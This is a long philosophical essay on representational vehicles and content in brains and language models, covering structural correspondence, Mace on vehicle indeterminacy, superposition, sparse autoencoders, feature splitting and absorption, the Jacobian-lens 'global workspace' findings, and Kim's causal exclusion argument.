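Other philosophers accept an imperfect match but require the system to use the resemblance. This requirement matters because almost any two things resemble each other structurally if we can pair their parts however we like. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, divides the requirement into two parts. Later processing must be sensitive to the relation between the internal states, and the system's success must depend on how well that relation matches something in the world.

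To see why we need the first question, suppose neurons differed slightly in colour and their shades happened to match some ordering of things around the animal. The match would represent nothing, because no process in the brain responds to the colour of neurons. To see why we need the second, suppose the distances in a frog's activation space happened to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. The frog's brain might well respond to the distances in its activation space, but the asteroids don't affect whether the frog catches its food.

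These questions let us answer part of Facchin's argument about place cells. In several models, a resting rat's brain uses the connections between place cells to find a short route to a goal. The route's success depends on how well the connections match the layout of the maze, not the smells that also affect the cells. A cell could therefore respond to smells but represent a place because of its role in planning. Facchin would say that the match is still too loose for a structural representation in his sense. But a looser match can be useful, as people can still reach the right station using an underground map with distorted distances.

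The evidence for language models is mixed. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues took the activations that colour words produce in three models and compared them with a standard measure of how similar the colours look. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, and the match was modest but statistically significant. Williams warns that the models may instead be exploiting a match with how people use the words. People use "turquoise" and "navy" in ways that reflect how the colours look, so a model that tracked only word use would also reflect the colours to some degree.

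Jack Merullo and colleagues found better evidence of causal sensitivity when they studied how language models name capital cities. At certain layers, the models added a particular vector to their activations, which changed the likely answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". As an invented example with two units, suppose "Poland" is at (5, 2) and "Warsaw" is at (6, 5), so the added vector is (1, 3). If "China" is at (2, 1), adding the same vector gives (3, 4), which should be where "Beijing" is. The researchers extracted the vector from the Poland case and added it for other countries. This often made the right capital the answer, or at least more likely, but it had no effect in 37% of cases.

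Here we can identify the same vehicle again, even though the model's total state is different each time, because the same step from one point to another recurs. Another model might have different units and a different vector, but we could still match the two vectors by what they do. Laakso and Cottrell's method could miss this kind of vehicle, because a small shift in a few cities' points might leave the ranking of distances unchanged but disrupt the common step.

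What counts as success depends on the model's task. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and that few people hear about it. A model that answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people will write. Like Coelho Mollo and Millière, Williams uses the model's training to decide which task it has, and treats it as an open empirical question whether a text-only model exploits its resemblance to the world.

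### Mace on re-identification

Scientists often decide that something is real by finding it again with different instruments, in different laboratories and at different times. In *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, Mace argues that this standard creates a problem for philosophers who think neural vehicles are real. To find a vehicle again, we have to know how two patterns must be alike to count as the same vehicle. If the vehicle is a train of spikes, for instance, we need to know whether the number of spikes matters, or their exact timing, or only the firing rate.

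A better instrument wouldn't settle this, because we would need to know which patterns are vehicles to tell whether it was detecting them. Interventions wouldn't settle it either, because they usually change several candidate vehicles at once.

In practice, neuroscientists solve the problem by coarse-graining. They smooth spike trains, average over electrodes or animals, and treat patterns as the same if they occur in roughly the same area and have the same function. Mace compares this to recognising the word "cat" in capitals, in another typeface or with a misprint. She adapts Shea's four conditions to describe the practice. A vehicle type should identify something that performs a function in an experimental task, leave out the details of particular cells and patterns, let researchers find the vehicle again in other systems, and help explain how the system performs the task.

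But a description can meet these conditions and still group together patterns the brain treats as different, or leave out a detail the brain depends on. Mace concludes that coarse-graining is good scientific practice but doesn't show that the resulting vehicles are real.

### Three candidates for a memory

In *On Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, Mace applies the argument to engrams. Scientists have proposed three main kinds of vehicle for a memory:

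- Molecules inside cells, such as certain kinds of RNA, or chemical changes that affect which genes a cell uses.
- Synapses that changed during learning.
- Ensembles, which are groups of neurons that become active together.

Mace distinguishes two ways we may fail to know what the vehicle is. The first, which she calls *vehicle indefinity*, is that we can't say where a candidate begins and ends. If researchers add a few neurons to an ensemble, they may have described the same vehicle more accurately or picked out a different one. The second, *vehicle disjunctivism*, is that we can't tell which of several candidates is the real vehicle. Even if we knew exactly which cells belonged to an ensemble, the memory might be in their synapses or molecules.

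Suppose a region has 1,000 neurons, and 50 are active when a mouse remembers a certain cage on Monday. When it remembers the cage again on Tuesday, 40 of the same cells are active, along with 10 others. The vehicle has changed if we require exactly the same cells, but not if we require only half of them. It is also the same if we require only that 5% of the region is active, but then every other memory that activates 50 cells has the same vehicle too. Coarse-graining by percentage makes vehicles easy to find again, but it leaves out which cells, synapses and molecules are involved. That is why Mace thinks coarse-graining may avoid the first problem but can't solve the second.

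Shea's original conditions narrow the choice a little. A kind of molecule that takes part in every memory would be common to all brains, but its presence couldn't explain why the mouse fears one cage and not another. A precise list of synapses might explain this for one mouse but would apply to no other. An ensemble identified by what activates it and what it causes could recur in other mice and explain their behaviour, but so could a pattern of synapses described just as coarsely. This supports Mace's claim that several candidates would remain.

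However, Mace asks only that vehicles help to explain performance of the task, which is weaker than Shea's condition that they explain correct performance on *new* examples. Researchers can use Shea's stronger condition to test their coarse-graining. If we count two ensembles as the same when they share half their cells, we should be able to use how much of the ensemble an unfamiliar cage activates to predict whether that cage will frighten the mouse. If a stricter cutoff predicts this better, we have a reason to prefer it that doesn't depend on what is convenient to measure.

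Mace recommends pragmatism about neural vehicles, accepting them because they are useful in research without claiming to have found the brain's own units. In reply to a reader, she adds that causal organisation provides much of the "real" explanation, while talk of representation helps connect that organisation to things outside the system. Her pragmatism is a reasonable response to current evidence about engrams. But she also says the indeterminacy is in our knowledge, so it can't show that there are no definite vehicles to find.

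Coarse-graining can also reflect how a system works rather than what interests the researcher. Shea gives the example of a computer in which any voltage from 0 to 1.4 counts as a 0 and any higher voltage as a 1. Engineers ignore the difference between 0.3 and 0.9 volts because the computer's transistors respond to both in the same way. Similarly, a grouping of brain states is right if later cells respond in the same way to every state in the group, and the same test applies to counting a neuron's spikes. With engrams, researchers usually don't know which differences affect later cells and which don't.

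### Egan's gloss and Heemskerk's reply

Mace argues against philosophers, including Egan, who are realists about vehicles but not about content. Heemskerk (2025) reconstructs Egan's argument in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*. Egan thinks a complete scientific explanation of a mental capacity has three parts: the mathematical function that a mechanism computes, the structures and steps by which it does so, and facts about what its states reliably vary with in normal surroundings. Saying that a state represents a face adds only a *gloss*, which connects the explanation to what we wanted to understand. A researcher could also say that the state represents two dots above a curved line, but "face" is more helpful to readers.

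According to Egan, content would belong to the explanation itself only if scientists used it to identify states, so that a change in content meant a change in the system, and some natural relation fixed it independently of what scientists find useful to say. She thinks it meets neither requirement. For example, a mechanism that sharpens changes in brightness computes the same function whatever we say it represents.

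Heemskerk accepts the two requirements but argues that content sometimes meets them. His example is a 2017 study in which Le Chang and Doris Tsao recorded from macaque brain cells that respond to faces. They described each face with 25 numbers for its shape, such as face width and eye height, and 25 for its appearance, such as skin texture. Each cell had its own 50 weights, and its response depended on the *dot product* of those weights and the face's 50 numbers, the same kind of weighted sum that a unit in an artificial network computes from its inputs.

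If a face were described by two numbers instead of 50, it might have the value 3 for shape and 1 for appearance. A cell with weights (1, 0) would respond with 3, which depends only on shape, while a cell with weights (0, 1) would respond with 1, which depends only on appearance. Both cells compute a dot product, so Heemskerk argues that Chang and Tsao must be distinguishing them by content. Location can't be the basis either, because both kinds of cell occurred in the same areas.

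Egan could reply that the cells compute different functions, since their weights differ. Heemskerk considers this reply and answers that the weights are arbitrary numbers until we know which features of a face they apply to. That is true, but Egan's explanation already includes facts about what each cell's activity varies with. If those facts are that one cell's activity varies with shape and the other's with appearance, it isn't clear what we add by calling shape and appearance their contents.

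Heemskerk's best answer is that content depends on what the brain can decode, not just on what a cell varies with. Chang and Tsao used the activity of about 200 cells to reconstruct the faces that the monkeys saw, but this doesn't show that the rest of the brain can do the same, just as a successful probe doesn't. Heemskerk therefore counts as content only the information that later areas can recover and use. This excludes much of what a cell happens to vary with, and the brain, not the researcher's audience, sets the limit. Chang and Tsao thought the monkeys' brains probably decode faces the way they did, but this still needs testing.

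Their result also affects how to interpret cells that seem to stand for one person. A cell with weights (1, 2) gives a response of 5 to both a face at (3, 1) and a different face at (1, 2). Other faces would give higher or lower values, so a test with a few photographs might suggest that the cell recognises an individual when it only measures a combination of features. But Chang and Tsao recorded from a different part of the brain than the one where researchers found the Aniston cell, and measuring facial features can't explain why a cell responds to a written name.

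If Heemskerk is right, we may have to know what a cell represents before we can say which cells in another monkey are of the same kind. Shea similarly thinks we have to work out a network's vehicles and their contents together. He finds clusters by presenting examples that the network classifies correctly, and justifies treating the clusters as vehicles by showing what their contents explain. But he insists that we must also be able to identify the vehicles by their internal properties, without mentioning what they represent. Egan could therefore accept that NETtalk has two broad clusters and call *vowel* and *consonant* a gloss on them. She would then have to explain the network's success with new words by saying only that their patterns fall into the right clusters, without mentioning what those words have in common with the old ones.

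## Learned features in language models

NETtalk had only a few dozen speech sounds to tell apart. A language model that predicts all kinds of text has to keep track of grammar, places, people, programming languages and much else, far more things than a layer has units. Many researchers think this is why a single unit often responds to things that have nothing in common. For example, *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) shows a unit in an image classifier that responds to two kinds of animal face and also to car bodies. Researchers call such units *polysemantic*, and call a unit *monosemantic* if it responds to one recognisable thing.

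Polysemantic units resemble neurons with mixed selectivity, and both raise doubt about whether a single cell or unit is the right place to look for content. On one influential view, the vehicles of content are directions in activation space. On this view, a unit looks confusing because its axis can cut across several of these directions, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains.

### Five features in two units

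Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied this idea in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Each network had to pass a list of features through a layer with fewer units than features, then reconstruct the list. When the features were rarely active, the networks learned to use *superposition*, storing more features than the layer had units, along directions that were not all perpendicular.

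With five features and two units, the directions pointed to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. If we turn the pentagon so that the first feature lies along the first unit's axis, each feature produces these activations:

| Feature | Direction | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| C | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| D | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 |
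| E | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Suppose only A is active, with a strength of 1. The network reads the features back by measuring how far the state lies along each feature's direction. This gives 1 for A, cos 72° ≈ 0.31 for B and E, and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 for C and D. The other four values are interference, since those features are absent. The network removes the interference by subtracting a threshold of about 0.31 and replacing negative results with zero, which leaves 0.69 for A and zero for the others. The reconstructed list is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where x is the original list, W stores the features in the two units, Wᵀ reads them back, b is the negative of the threshold, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

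The method fails for five of the ten possible pairs of features, those that are not neighbours. If A and C are both active, the readout for each is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which is below the threshold, while the readout for B is 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. The network therefore fails to detect the two features that are present and detects one that is absent. Neighbouring pairs, such as A and B, are read correctly. If each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together on only about 2% of inputs. If each is active half the time, this happens on 81% of inputs, and storing all five would not be worthwhile. *From Approximation to Emergence* suggests that rare features are therefore good candidates for superposition, while common features, or ones that matter for safety, may need directions with less interference.

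The first unit lies exactly along A's direction, but B and E activate it too. If its activation can't go below zero, as in many networks, it responds to three of the five features, and we can't tell a strong B from a weak A by looking at this unit alone. A researcher who collected only the inputs that activate it most would find A every time and might conclude that it responds only to A.

Real layers have many more than two units. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the typical case as one with far more units than features active at once, far more features than units, and far more possible patterns of active features than features. With 1,000 units and 10,000 features, of which ten are active at a time, there are about 3 × 10³³ possible patterns. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.03, so each active feature interferes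 with the others far less than in the pentagon.

If there are more features than units, some features must share units, but others can still have one to themselves. *Toy Models of Superposition* reports monosemantic and polysemantic units in the same layer, both in its small networks and in real ones. In the image classifier InceptionV1, the share of polysemantic units increased with depth, perhaps because the later layers detect rarer things. Elhage and colleagues expected this mixture to be common in large networks, but were much less sure about neat shapes like the pentagon.

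Superposition also isn't the only possible cause of polysemantic units, as *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* points out. The layer that represented four animals had two units for two properties, size and wildness, so it didn't need superposition. Its units responded to mixtures of the two properties only because it represented them along directions that weren't aligned with individual units.

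*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) suggests thinking of a polysemantic network as a compressed version of a larger, imaginary one in which every concept has its own unit. If that is right, Chalmers's claim that single nodes lack meaning could be true of the actual network and false of the larger one, although the two compute nearly the same thing. The review also describes an attempt to reduce polysemanticity by training networks with a different activation function. More of the units became monosemantic, but the others became harder to interpret.

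### How a sparse autoencoder works

To recover the directions in a real network, researchers train a second network called a *sparse autoencoder*. It tries to describe each state of a layer as a sum of a few directions taken from a long list, its *dictionary*. The standard version works as follows:

1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activations x of one layer at each token.
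2. Compute f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ), a list with many more entries than x. Each entry, or *latent*, says how strongly one direction in the dictionary is present.
3. Reconstruct the state as x̂ = W_d f + b_d, which multiplies each direction by its latent and adds the results.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss, ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ), and repeat.

The first part of the loss penalises a bad reconstruction and the second penalises activity in the latents, with λ setting the balance. Every direction is fixed at length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by making the latents smaller and the directions longer. In the pentagon, A and B together produce the state (1.31, 0.95). The autoencoder could reconstruct this state perfectly as 1.31 of the first unit's axis plus 0.95 of the second's, with a penalty of 2.26λ. It could also reconstruct it perfectly as A plus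 B, the real features, with a penalty of only 2λ, so the loss is lower for the real features.

The researcher chooses n, the dictionary size, before training begins. Nothing in the loss says how many features the language model has.

Once researchers have a dictionary, they test its latents in two main ways. To learn what information a latent carries, they read the texts on which it is active, whether weakly or strongly, and check whether one description covers them. To learn whether the model uses that information, they *steer* the model by adding the latent's direction to the activations as the model writes, and check whether the text changes to match the description. Steering resembles activating a mouse's place cells in the wrong part of the track, because in both cases the experimenter predicts a particular mistake. But researchers often push a latent far beyond its normal range, and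 a direction that can change the text then may do little within that range.

### From Arabic script to the Golden Gate Bridge

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a language model with a single layer of 512 units. They trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 latents and studied one with 4,096 most closely. One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training data but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. Steering with this latent made the model write in Arabic. The most similar single unit responded to a mixture of languages other than English.

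A year later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained them on the *residual stream*, a running list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, in other languages and in photographs, although the dictionary's training data contained only text. Like the Jennifer Aniston cell, it responds to a word and a picture that have no shape or colour in common. Unlike the neuroscientists, the researchers could also test what happens when it is active and the input is not about the bridge. When they held it at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

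These dictionaries were incomplete. Fewer than 300 latents were active on a typical token, and the reconstructions missed up to 35% of the variance in the model's activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the latents never became active. The model could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them.

In 2025 Anthropic's researchers began to trace how features affect one another. They trained *transcoders*, which predict the output of part of the network from its input, and graphed how the transcoders' latents influenced one another. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active as an intermediate step before it answered "Austin". Replacing them with features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". The team reported that its graphs gave a satisfying explanation for only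 about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

Autoencoders did worse where there was a simpler method to compare them with. Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that an ordinary linear probe on a model's activations recognised harmful requests better than probes that used an autoencoder's latents, especially when the requests were unlike those in the training data. The activations therefore contained a useful direction that the autoencoder had missed or broken up.

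### Dictionaries of different sizes

In *feature splitting*, several more specific latents in a larger dictionary take the place of a single latent in a smaller one. The smallest dictionary that Bricken's team trained had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Their dictionary with 4,096 latents had three: one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. If learned features are the network's own units of content, the larger dictionary should instead have kept the single base64 latent and added features that the smaller one missed.

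In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Patrick Leask and colleagues tested whether the learned units are canonical, meaning unique, complete (with nothing missing) and atomic (with no unit made of others). They trained eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents on one layer of GPT-2, then moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Latents whose overlap with every latent already there was below about 0.7 usually improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. Latents with more overlap usually made it worse unless they replaced the latents they resembled, so the larger dictionary described some of the same information in a different way.

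To test whether the latents were atomic, Leask's team trained a second autoencoder on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. The second autoencoder had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to describe each direction, capturing about 55% of the variance. It described the direction for Einstein, for example, as a combination of *scientist*, *Germany* and *famous person*. So the latents in the large dictionaries weren't atomic, and the small dictionaries left some features out.

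This is strong evidence against treating any one dictionary as the list of a network's features, but the Einstein direction may still have content. A cell that fires only when a light and a tone occur together can represent the combination. Similarly, a later layer might respond to *Einstein* in a way it wouldn't to any other famous German scientist, though we would have to check whether it does.

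David Chanin and colleagues describe a more serious problem in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They tested whether dictionaries had latents for the first letter of a word, because we know the right answer for every word. A latent that seemed to mean *begins with S* would fail to activate on a few words, such as "short", for no obvious reason. The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose the state for "short" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for beginning with S and one for the word itself. Two separate latents would each have a value of 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. A single latent pointing halfway between the directions would have a value of √2, for a penalty of only about 1.41λ. The latent for "short" therefore *absorbs* the information about its first letter, and the general latent no longer needs to activate for that word.

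The information that "short" begins with "s" would still be in the model's activations, but the dictionary would have assigned it to a different latent. A researcher who relied on the general latent might therefore wrongly conclude that the model had misrepresented "short" as beginning with some other letter. Chanin's team found that changing the dictionary's size or sparsity wasn't enough to solve the problem.

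Thomas Heap and colleagues tested whether the method needs a trained network in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025). They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models, which had 70 million to about 7 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. They then had a language model describe each latent from some examples and use the description to predict which other texts would activate it. On average, the predictions were about as good for the random networks as for the trained ones.

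The sparsity of words helps explain this result. Only one word occurs at each position, and a random network passes on a scrambled version of its input that an autoencoder can partly unscramble. The latents from random networks also tended to respond to particular tokens, whereas those from trained networks more often responded to varied text with a common subject. Because a random network has learned nothing, none of its later layers has learned to use a direction for *dog*. A latent can therefore pass the test by activation without being a vehicle of content, much as wall texture can be easy to decode from a rat's brain without affecting the rat's search for food.

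In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that feature splitting is a problem only if we assume that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and cells without asking which is the real level. On this view, we should judge a dictionary by how well it helps us understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene. The best dictionary for controlling a model's output may not be the best for detecting deception.

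This works well for base64. If one later layer responds to any base64 and another only to the digits, both groupings are correct and the model has content at both grains. It works less well for absorption, because later layers are unlikely to use the category *begins with S, except for "short"*. We can be pluralists about grain and still reject a grouping that the network doesn't use. Splitting also makes it harder to meet Shea's condition that different networks can share a vehicle, since we may find a match between two models at one dictionary size and not at another.

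### Some single units do have clear meanings

The best-known monosemantic unit in a language model predates all of these dictionaries. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever trained a network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One unit tracked whether a review was favourable. Using only this unit, they classified film reviews as positive or negative with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% using all 4,096. When they fixed the unit's value while the network was generating text, it wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews accordingly.

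This unit carries information about sentiment, and changing it has the effect we would expect if it represented sentiment. The accuracy figures show that a network with thousands of units can make a fairly abstract property almost entirely readable from one of them, without anyone designing it to. They don't show that the other units lack the information, because those units might repeat it.

There is also a general reason to expect single units to matter. In most layers, the activation function acts on each unit separately, so the units' axes affect the computation in a way that other directions don't. The residual stream is different. Layers only add to it and read weighted sums from it, so in principle we could rotate all its axes and adjust the weights to match without changing what the model does.

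In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2025), Aryaman Arora and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, compared units with autoencoder latents for tracing causes. Earlier comparisons had often used what a layer of units adds to the residual stream. Arora's team used the units' activations instead, and found that they gave explanations about as sparse as the latents did. On a test of subject-verb agreement, about a hundred units were enough to control the model's behaviour. In a task like the one about Dallas, small groups of units corresponded to steps such as going from a city to its state, and changing their activations changed the answer.

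These results remove one of the main reasons for preferring dictionaries, the claim that explanations in terms of single units are always too complicated. They don't show that each of the hundred units has a meaning, because a unit that matters to verb agreement may also matter to many tasks that nobody tested, as the "Donkey Kong transistor" presumably would. Where researchers had to change a small group of units to change the answer, the group is a better candidate for the vehicle than any of its members.

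### Directions, distances and weights

In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory rejects the usual assumption in the search for features that all of a model's content has the same kind of vehicle. A language contains words that refer to things, sentences that can be true or false, and ways of marking a question or a command, and he sees no reason to expect a network to be simpler. He accepts that directions in activation space carry content, but thinks that distances between activations can too, and that we should distinguish both from what the model stores in its weights.

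Distances matter because of *attention heads*, the parts of a language model that move information from one token to another. An attention head computes a list of numbers called a *query* for the current token and a *key* for each earlier one. It multiplies each number in the query by the corresponding number in a key, adds the products, and takes most of its information from the tokens with the highest totals. For example, if the query is (1, 2) and two earlier tokens have the keys (3, 1) and (−1, 1), the totals are 5 and 1. The usual conversion into shares then gives the first token about 98% of the head's attention. If the queries and keys are all vectors of the same magnitude, a higher total means a smaller distance. The head is therefore sensitive to a relation between two states that we couldn't find by examining either one alone.

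Mallory holds that a relation between vehicles represents something only if some operation uses that relation. The network with the sentiment unit was *recurrent*, an older kind that compresses everything it has read into a single state. According to Mallory, such networks have no operation for comparing the states for different words, so the distances between those states represent nothing, however well they match distances in the world. The same distances could have content in a model with attention heads.

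His requirement also usefully limits his pluralism. A model's activations have countless relations to one another, and only those that some operation exploits are candidates. His account is harder to apply to weights. The weights that enable a model to answer "Paris" when someone asks for the capital of France stay the same while it processes a text about football. They are like the connections between Anna's neurons when she isn't thinking about her brother. We could say that they represent the fact, or only that they enable the model to produce a state that does.

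Williams and colleagues trace some of the confusion in this field to the use of "feature" for both vehicles and contents. Leask's team found that dictionaries of different sizes contained different features, which shows that an autoencoder doesn't settle what the vehicles are. This leaves open whether GPT-2 has states about Einstein. Conversely, someone might know exactly which direction the "bridge" latent uses but not whether its content is the bridge, famous sights in San Francisco or text that mentions the bridge.

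The word also doesn't distinguish between kinds of content. Williams and colleagues credit Chalmers with the point that a state could represent an object, a property, a relation or a whole fact, such as Paris being the capital of France. A dictionary that lists *Paris*, *capital* and *France* as active doesn't show whether or how the model has combined them.

### Representations that many parts of a model can use

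In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for features without starting from sparsity. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they searched for states that make a model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A small change to the residual stream h at layer ℓ and position t changes the final layer at that position and at later positions t′. The *Jacobian*, ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, is the table of these effects. The researchers' method, the *Jacobian lens* or J-lens, averages the Jacobian over 1,000 texts and all later positions, then combines the result with the weights that turn the final layer into words. This gives one direction per layer for each token in the model's vocabulary. The averaging separates a general tendency to make the model say "spider" from a state's effects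 in a single text.

At most layers in the middle of the model, about 25 of these directions were active at once. The researchers call the set of states that can be built from a few such directions the *J-space*. It never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations, but it had a large effect on the answers. For example, when the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the direction for "spider" became active, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing it with the direction for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden step of this kind, such replacements produced the expected answer 70% of the time.

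The researchers also tested whether other directions would have worked as well. They recorded the model's average state when asked about a concept, and split this state into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part carried only 6–7% of the variance. When the task was to think of an item in a category and name it, swapping the J-space part for another concept's brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. An analysis that looked for the directions with the most variance, such as principal components analysis, could easily have missed the part with the larger effect on the model's answers.

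The model could use the same direction to answer different kinds of question. Exchanging the direction for "France" for the one for "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, argues that if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the exchange would have changed at most one answer. But across countries, months, animals and numbers, such exchanges worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, perhaps because the model's states for small numbers don't line up with the directions for number words.

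After the model read a passage in Spanish, exchanging "Spanish" for "French" made it name French as the language and Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. So the model seems to have at least two vehicles for the passage's language, which different parts of the computation use. If so, we can't ask which state represents the language without saying what the model is doing with it. Mallory originally required each vehicle in a structured system to have a different content, but he now accepts that several can have the same one.

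Gurnee and colleagues then found that, in the middle layers, the next block of units amplified these directions about ten times as strongly as it amplified random ones. It amplified the directions in which single units write to the residual stream no more than random ones. This suggests that the most widely available contents in the model belong to patterns, not to the outputs of single units. The measurement is approximate because it tests each direction by itself, while a direction's effect may depend on what else is active.

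There is also a risk of circularity, because the J-lens selects directions for their effect on later words, so we should expect them to have unusually large effects inside the model as well. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long raise this point in a commentary Anthropic published with the paper. They still consider it a real discovery that the same directions take part in hidden steps of reasoning. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of language models, reproduced the main results on another company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B.

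The J-lens doesn't solve the problem of canonical features, since its dictionary is just the model's vocabulary. Nanda gives the example of a model that splits numbers into single digits. The model may well have a direction for twenty-two, but the lens has no token to match it with. Similarly, *prompt injection*, an attempt to control a model with instructions hidden in a text, appears in the lens as two separate words, and a list of active words doesn't show how the model relates them.

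### Availability and experience

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the *global workspace*, a proposed system in the brain that makes a small amount of information available to many specialised processes at once. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when it is made available in this way. Gurnee and colleagues' claim is about *access consciousness*, the availability of information for reasoning, report and the control of action. Philosophers distinguish this from *phenomenal consciousness*, or what it is like to be in a certain state. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences in this second sense.

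Butlin and his co-authors find the case for a workspace mostly convincing, but not yet conclusive. They see strong support for a privileged set of representations that the model can report and reason with. It would take more evidence to show that these form a single stream, with limited capacity and shared mechanisms that control what enters. The states used in arithmetic and those used in creative writing might be largely unrelated, each widely available for its own reasons. A workspace in the theory's full sense would also have to connect specialised modules, and the paper doesn't claim to have found any.

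Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), the neuroscientists who developed the theory's best-known version, draw a bolder conclusion. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they hold that being conscious of information is the same thing as having it enter the workspace. On this view, the results are evidence of some degree of consciousness. But they also list important differences between the model and people, including that the model has no body and no lasting memories of events. In the same collection, Butlin and his co-authors remain highly uncertain about phenomenal consciousness, partly because a theory that explains which human states are conscious may leave out conditions that every living human brain meets.

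This dispute has little bearing on whether the direction for "spider" is about spiders. The direction becomes active when a spider is relevant, and swapping it for another leads to a predictable mistake. This evidence that it is about spiders would be just as good if the model had no experiences. The dispute also doesn't favour one kind of vehicle. Dehaene and Naccache expect the brain's workspace to depend on special cells with long connections, whereas the J-space is a set of directions in units that also carry other information. They regard this difference as an implementation detail, largely irrelevant to whether a machine could be conscious.

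Gurnee and colleagues also found the J-space in a version of the model trained only to predict text, but its contents there didn't consistently reflect any one point of view. After the further training that turns a model into an assistant, the J-space began to contain the assistant's own reactions, such as a warning about a dangerous dose of medicine, while the model was still reading the user's message. If this is right, a model can have representations that are widely available for reasoning before it has anything like a stable self.

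## Circuits and causal abstraction

When researchers replaced a language model's direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", its answer changed from 8 legs to 6. The direction seems to have caused the answer, but one could object that only the individual units did, because the activations of the units in one layer completely determine what happens in the next. The same objection applies to populations of neurons. If it is right, the coarse-grained states that many authors take to be vehicles of content have no effects, so they can't explain what an animal or a network does.

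### Causal exclusion

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim raised this objection against the view that mental states have physical effects without being identical to physical states. His principle, which *Kim on Causal Exclusion* quotes from a work of 1996, is that an event can't have more than one sufficient cause unless it is *overdetermined*, as when two bullets hit a man at once and either would have killed him. Suppose Anna waves when she recognises her brother. We can apply Kim's principle to her brain as follows:

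1. The exact spikes of certain cells were a sufficient cause of the wave.
2. The firing rates of those cells are not the same thing as their exact spikes, because different spikes could have given the same rates.
3. The wave was not overdetermined.
4. Therefore the firing rates did not cause the wave.

Kim's argument doesn't help anyone who wants to favour single neurons over populations. A neuron's spikes depend on the movements of ions, and those depend on smaller things. Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, asks whether the argument would make all causation above the level of fundamental physics an illusion. If it would, a single neuron has no more causal power than a population does.

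Kim's argument is about coarse states, however many cells they involve. The exact activity of a thousand cells is just the activity of each cell taken together, so it doesn't compete with the cells as a cause. A defender of population codes therefore has to answer Kim only where the code ignores some differences between patterns of activity.

### Causes that match their effects

Stephen Yablo replies that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, including enough detail to make the difference and no more. In his example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet tile. The cause is the tile's being red. Its being scarlet is too specific, since the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson tile, and its being coloured is too general, since the pigeon wouldn't have pecked at a blue one.

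We can apply this test to the neuron that fires three spikes in ten time slots. Suppose another cell fires if it receives at least three spikes. The cause of its firing is then that it received at least three. The exact pattern is too specific to be the cause, because any of the other 119 patterns with three spikes would have had the same effect. "At least one spike" is too general, because a single spike would not have made the cell fire.

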